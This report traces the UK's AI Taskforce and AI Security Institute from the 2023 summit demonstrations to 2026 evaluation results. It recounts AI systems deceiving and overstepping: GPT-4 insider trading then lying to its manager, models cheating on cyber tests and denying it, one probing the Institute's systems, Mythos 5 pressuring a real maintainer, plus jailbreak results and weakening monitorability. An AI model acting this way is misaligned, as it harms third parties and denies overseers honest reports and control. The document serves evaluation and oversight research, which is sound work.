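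The complete system has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each of which combines a conventional processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The first phase supplied 168 of them, or about 3%, and the second phase supplied the other 5,280. In the first months of 2025, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU hours on the first phase, an amount the full machine could provide in less than a day.

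Construction cost £225 million, and the government is also paying £75 million in running costs over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. Construction alone cost more than twice the Taskforce's initial budget, so the Taskforce cannot have been the main funder. Its "support" was probably advice and advocacy inside government.

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for researchers. Academics and companies can apply to use it, and start-ups gained access later, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. It is unclear whether the Institute has used it for safety research. The claim clearly passes the second step of the four-step test, because the machine exists, but it has not been shown to pass the third.

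In the meantime the Taskforce relied on No10 Data Science, a team in Downing Street, for the computing its researchers needed for fine-tuning and interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Hogarth did not say how much it could provide. The delay probably did little harm to the testing of commercial models, because a model used over the internet runs on the company's computers. A government needs large machines of its own mainly to train models or to work on weights it holds. Officials were not asking the leading companies for weights in November 2023, so even a finished Isambard-AI could not have been used to study the inside of those companies' models, though it could have helped with models whose weights anyone can download. The AI Security Institute now advertises "substantial funding and computing resources" to recruits, but does not say there whether these include Isambard-AI.

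## Checking what was tested and published

In its October report, the Taskforce promised only one output for a fixed date, the summit demonstrations. The team gave them on 1 November 2023 and covered all four promised topics. Ministers said in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the demonstrations had helped inform attendees about the risks of frontier AI.

### What the summit audience saw

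The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the fullest official account, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, on 9 February 2024. It included work by the government alone, by the government with partners, and by partners alone. Officials wrote that the purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field.

For the research on misuse, specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored a language model against experts on each one. They concluded that models then in use might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores were based on expert judgement, and the study had no comparison group of novices working without a model, so it did not directly measure how much a model helps a novice. Models mostly gave users about the same information as web searches. They could also guide a user through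 a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

Faculty tested safeguards and found that simple methods defeated them immediately, while more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. Government researchers gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

To study societal harm, the team asked a model for career advice for fictional teenagers who differed in sex or in their parents' occupations. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. It recommended becoming a historian to the less affluent teenager 74% of the time. The team also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators and found that newer models produced better images but still reproduced stereotypes.

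The Taskforce relied on partners for its demonstrations on loss of control. METR, formerly ARC Evals, showed an AI agent instructed to steal a volunteer student's login details. An agent is a system that carries out a series of actions with little human input. This one planned a scam, researched the student and drafted an email, but could not complete the remaining steps. Redwood Research had a strong model write code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model check it. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

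### Apollo Research's demonstration

Apollo's demonstration attracted the most press coverage. Its researchers set up GPT-4, an OpenAI model already on public sale, as a trading agent for a fictional company in a simulated market. The agent could make trades, send emails and write its reasoning in a private notepad. Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, described the sequence in Apollo's video:

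1. A user told the agent that the company had struggled for several quarters and badly needed a turnaround.
2. The user passed on news of an unannounced merger, and warned that management would not want the agent to trade on it. GPT-4 held back at first, with the reasoning that a trade was too risky.
3. The user added pressure. The merger announcement was hours away, a downturn might finish the company, and everyone was counting on the agent.
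4. GPT-4 bought the shares. Its written reasoning was that failing to act seemed riskier than insider trading.
5. In a separate chat with its manager, GPT-4 attributed the trade to market information and internal discussion. When the manager asked directly about the tip, it denied knowing of it.

According to AISI, GPT-4 bought the shares in 70% of runs and "frequently" lied when the manager asked about the tip. The official account gives no percentage for the lies. GPT-4 therefore traded illegally and then lied about it in at most 70% of runs, and probably fewer.

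Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls the behaviour consistent, but the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying it was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and more of an accident. Both descriptions can be right, because GPT-4 repeated the behaviour when researchers reran the same scenario, but Hobbhahn said that models would not act this way in most situations and that his team had to search for one where they did.

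Apollo showed that a model on sale in 2023 could deceive its user without being told to, and one good example is enough to refute the claim that this cannot happen. But Apollo picked the scenario because it produced the behaviour, so the 70% rate does not show how often GPT-4 deceived real customers. Estimating that would require a range of situations chosen before anyone knew the results, repeated runs and a clear rule for what counts as deception. Such a test could also compare models or track them over time, but it could miss a rare failure that its designers had not thought to look for. A determined search for a single example might find that failure.

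Other researchers could check the result because Apollo published a technical report and they could use GPT-4 themselves. The result therefore meets the fourth step of the test for the Taskforce's claims. Most of the credit belongs to Apollo, a Taskforce partner, and the work needed no special access to a model.

### From Taskforce to Institute

Four days before the October report, Sunak had announced that the safety work would continue in a permanent institute. It opened on 2 November with Hogarth still in the chair and the Taskforce's advisory board in place, according to the UK government. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the Institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and three functions:

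- to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems;
- to drive basic research on AI safety, including by outside researchers;
- to help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information, on a voluntary basis.

The Taskforce's two other tasks stayed with DSIT, so the Institute's job was narrower than the Taskforce's and easier to judge.

The Institute was not a regulator and described its work as "a secondary check" on developers. A regulator's decision to block a product is visible, but the Institute can give its findings to a developer privately, and outsiders then cannot tell whether the test was any good or changed anything. Published results are therefore the main public evidence that such an organisation can do its job.

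The February 2024 paper also described how the Institute would test models. Automated question sets would give a broad but shallow picture of a model's knowledge. Experts would then probe the model in more depth and try to break its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Uplift studies would compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations would test how well a model could plan and act with software tools. The Institute could not test every new model, so it would choose models by their estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

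### The first published results

AISI published its first results from testing models on 20 May 2024, 203 days after the October report. The delay is shorter if findings are defined more loosely. The research prepared for the summit appeared in official form 102 days after the report, and Apollo posted a summary of its own work six days after it.

The May results came from tests in April of five large language models that the public could already use. The Institute identified the models only by colour: Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

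| Area | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones | The strongest models solved over half of the high-school set but struggled with the university set |
| Chemistry and biology | Over 600 private questions, also put to human experts | Most models did about as well as the experts; Yellow and Green did somewhat worse |
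| Agents | Software tasks that take a person under an hour, and others that take from four to 20 hours | Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones; Green completed under 10% of the short tasks |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with and without an attempt to get round the safeguards | With such an attempt, every model tested complied with almost every request at least once in five tries |

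In the "capture the flag" cyber challenges, a model must solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. Some of the public challenges may have been in the models' training data, which would have let them score well from memory. The Institute wrote its 10 private challenges to check for this, and the models did about as well on those.

The science test was also carefully designed. The human experts had doctorates or relevant work experience, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Another AI model marked the answers, and in a check against human markers it accepted a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers scored 0.52, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between the humans. Some of the human baselines came from very few people, with only three experts answering the advanced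 chemistry questions.

These evaluations used set tasks and repeated attempts, which made them a clear advance on the summit demonstrations. But answering a question about biology is different from carrying out an experiment, and the tests did not measure whether a model made a person with harmful aims more capable. Hogarth had forecast much stronger models for the first half of 2024. The Institute published its results within that period, but they covered models already on sale. By then, as Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, it had also tested at least one model before release, but it had not published those results.

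Ten days earlier, ministers had announced the public release of Inspect, the software behind the tests. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes it as a code library that lets testers give a model a set of tasks, supply it with tools and score the results. Anyone can use it for free. The release let outsiders examine the Institute's method and run their own tests the same way, though they could not repeat tests that used private questions. In November 2024 the Institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

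### Named and unreleased models

AISI and its American counterpart jointly published the first reports on named models tested before release, the kind of work the Taskforce had been set up to do. The first, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 19 November 2024, 386 days after the October 2023 report. The second, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of results on more than 30 systems. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

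The Institute also reported the kind of uplift result that was missing at the summit. People without scientific training wrote plans for a laboratory procedure, some using a frontier model and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher in the group with the model (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Safeguards had become stronger in some models, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. However, the Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

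By 2026 the cyber tests had become much harder. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI judged the Anthropic model a step up from earlier ones, at a time when models' cyber performance was already improving fast. The tests included two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed the other, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. These results show that the model can complete both attacks, but ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

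More capable models also made the tests harder to run and interpret. In July the AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had examined for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Institute treated its figures as minimums because its detection system may have missed some cases. When a set-up error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's own systems. Such cheating can make a model look better at hacking than it is, unless testers check how it reached each answer.

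A more serious incident came to light the same month. AISI (2026) reported that models in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had given the models internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October.

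On 2 December the Institute published research on whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. The usual method is to have another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this method depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their evidence came from tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave with customers, although it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The problem affects every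 evaluation of a model's conduct that the Institute runs.

### Narrow, convenient or hard to verify?

The early tests can be criticised as narrow, convenient for the companies and hard to verify. AISI conceded much of the first point in May 2024, when it called its results a snapshot and said they gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. It planned longer scientific tasks, more realistic cyber tests and controlled trials of uplift. All three had appeared in its published work by spring 2026, so the early tests seem to have been narrow because the team was new, not because of a settled policy.

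It is harder to tell whether the tests suited the companies. The Institute's stated rule was to choose models by risk, but it could test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent. In 2024 it also spared companies embarrassment by keeping results anonymous. But in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and in October it published its inquiry into Mythos 5. It would probably not have published either if it were protecting the companies that supply it with models. Consent still limits what it can examine, though. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

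The strongest complaint was about verification. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the first results were partial, that the Institute had not named the models, and that nobody outside knew whether it had tested the latest versions. The Institute replied that publishing its methods in detail would let others manipulate the tests. That is a good reason to keep test questions private, because a developer could train a model on them, but not to withhold the name of a model already on sale. The Institute also said in May 2024 that it was setting up an outside panel to review future publications.

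Since November 2024, AISI has named the models in many of its reports, though not in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results and does not compare developers. Outsiders still cannot rerun the private tests. They have a better chance of checking AISI's work on models that anyone can download, which can also be tested without a company's consent. In 2026, AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other laboratories can test both models to see whether they find a similar gap.
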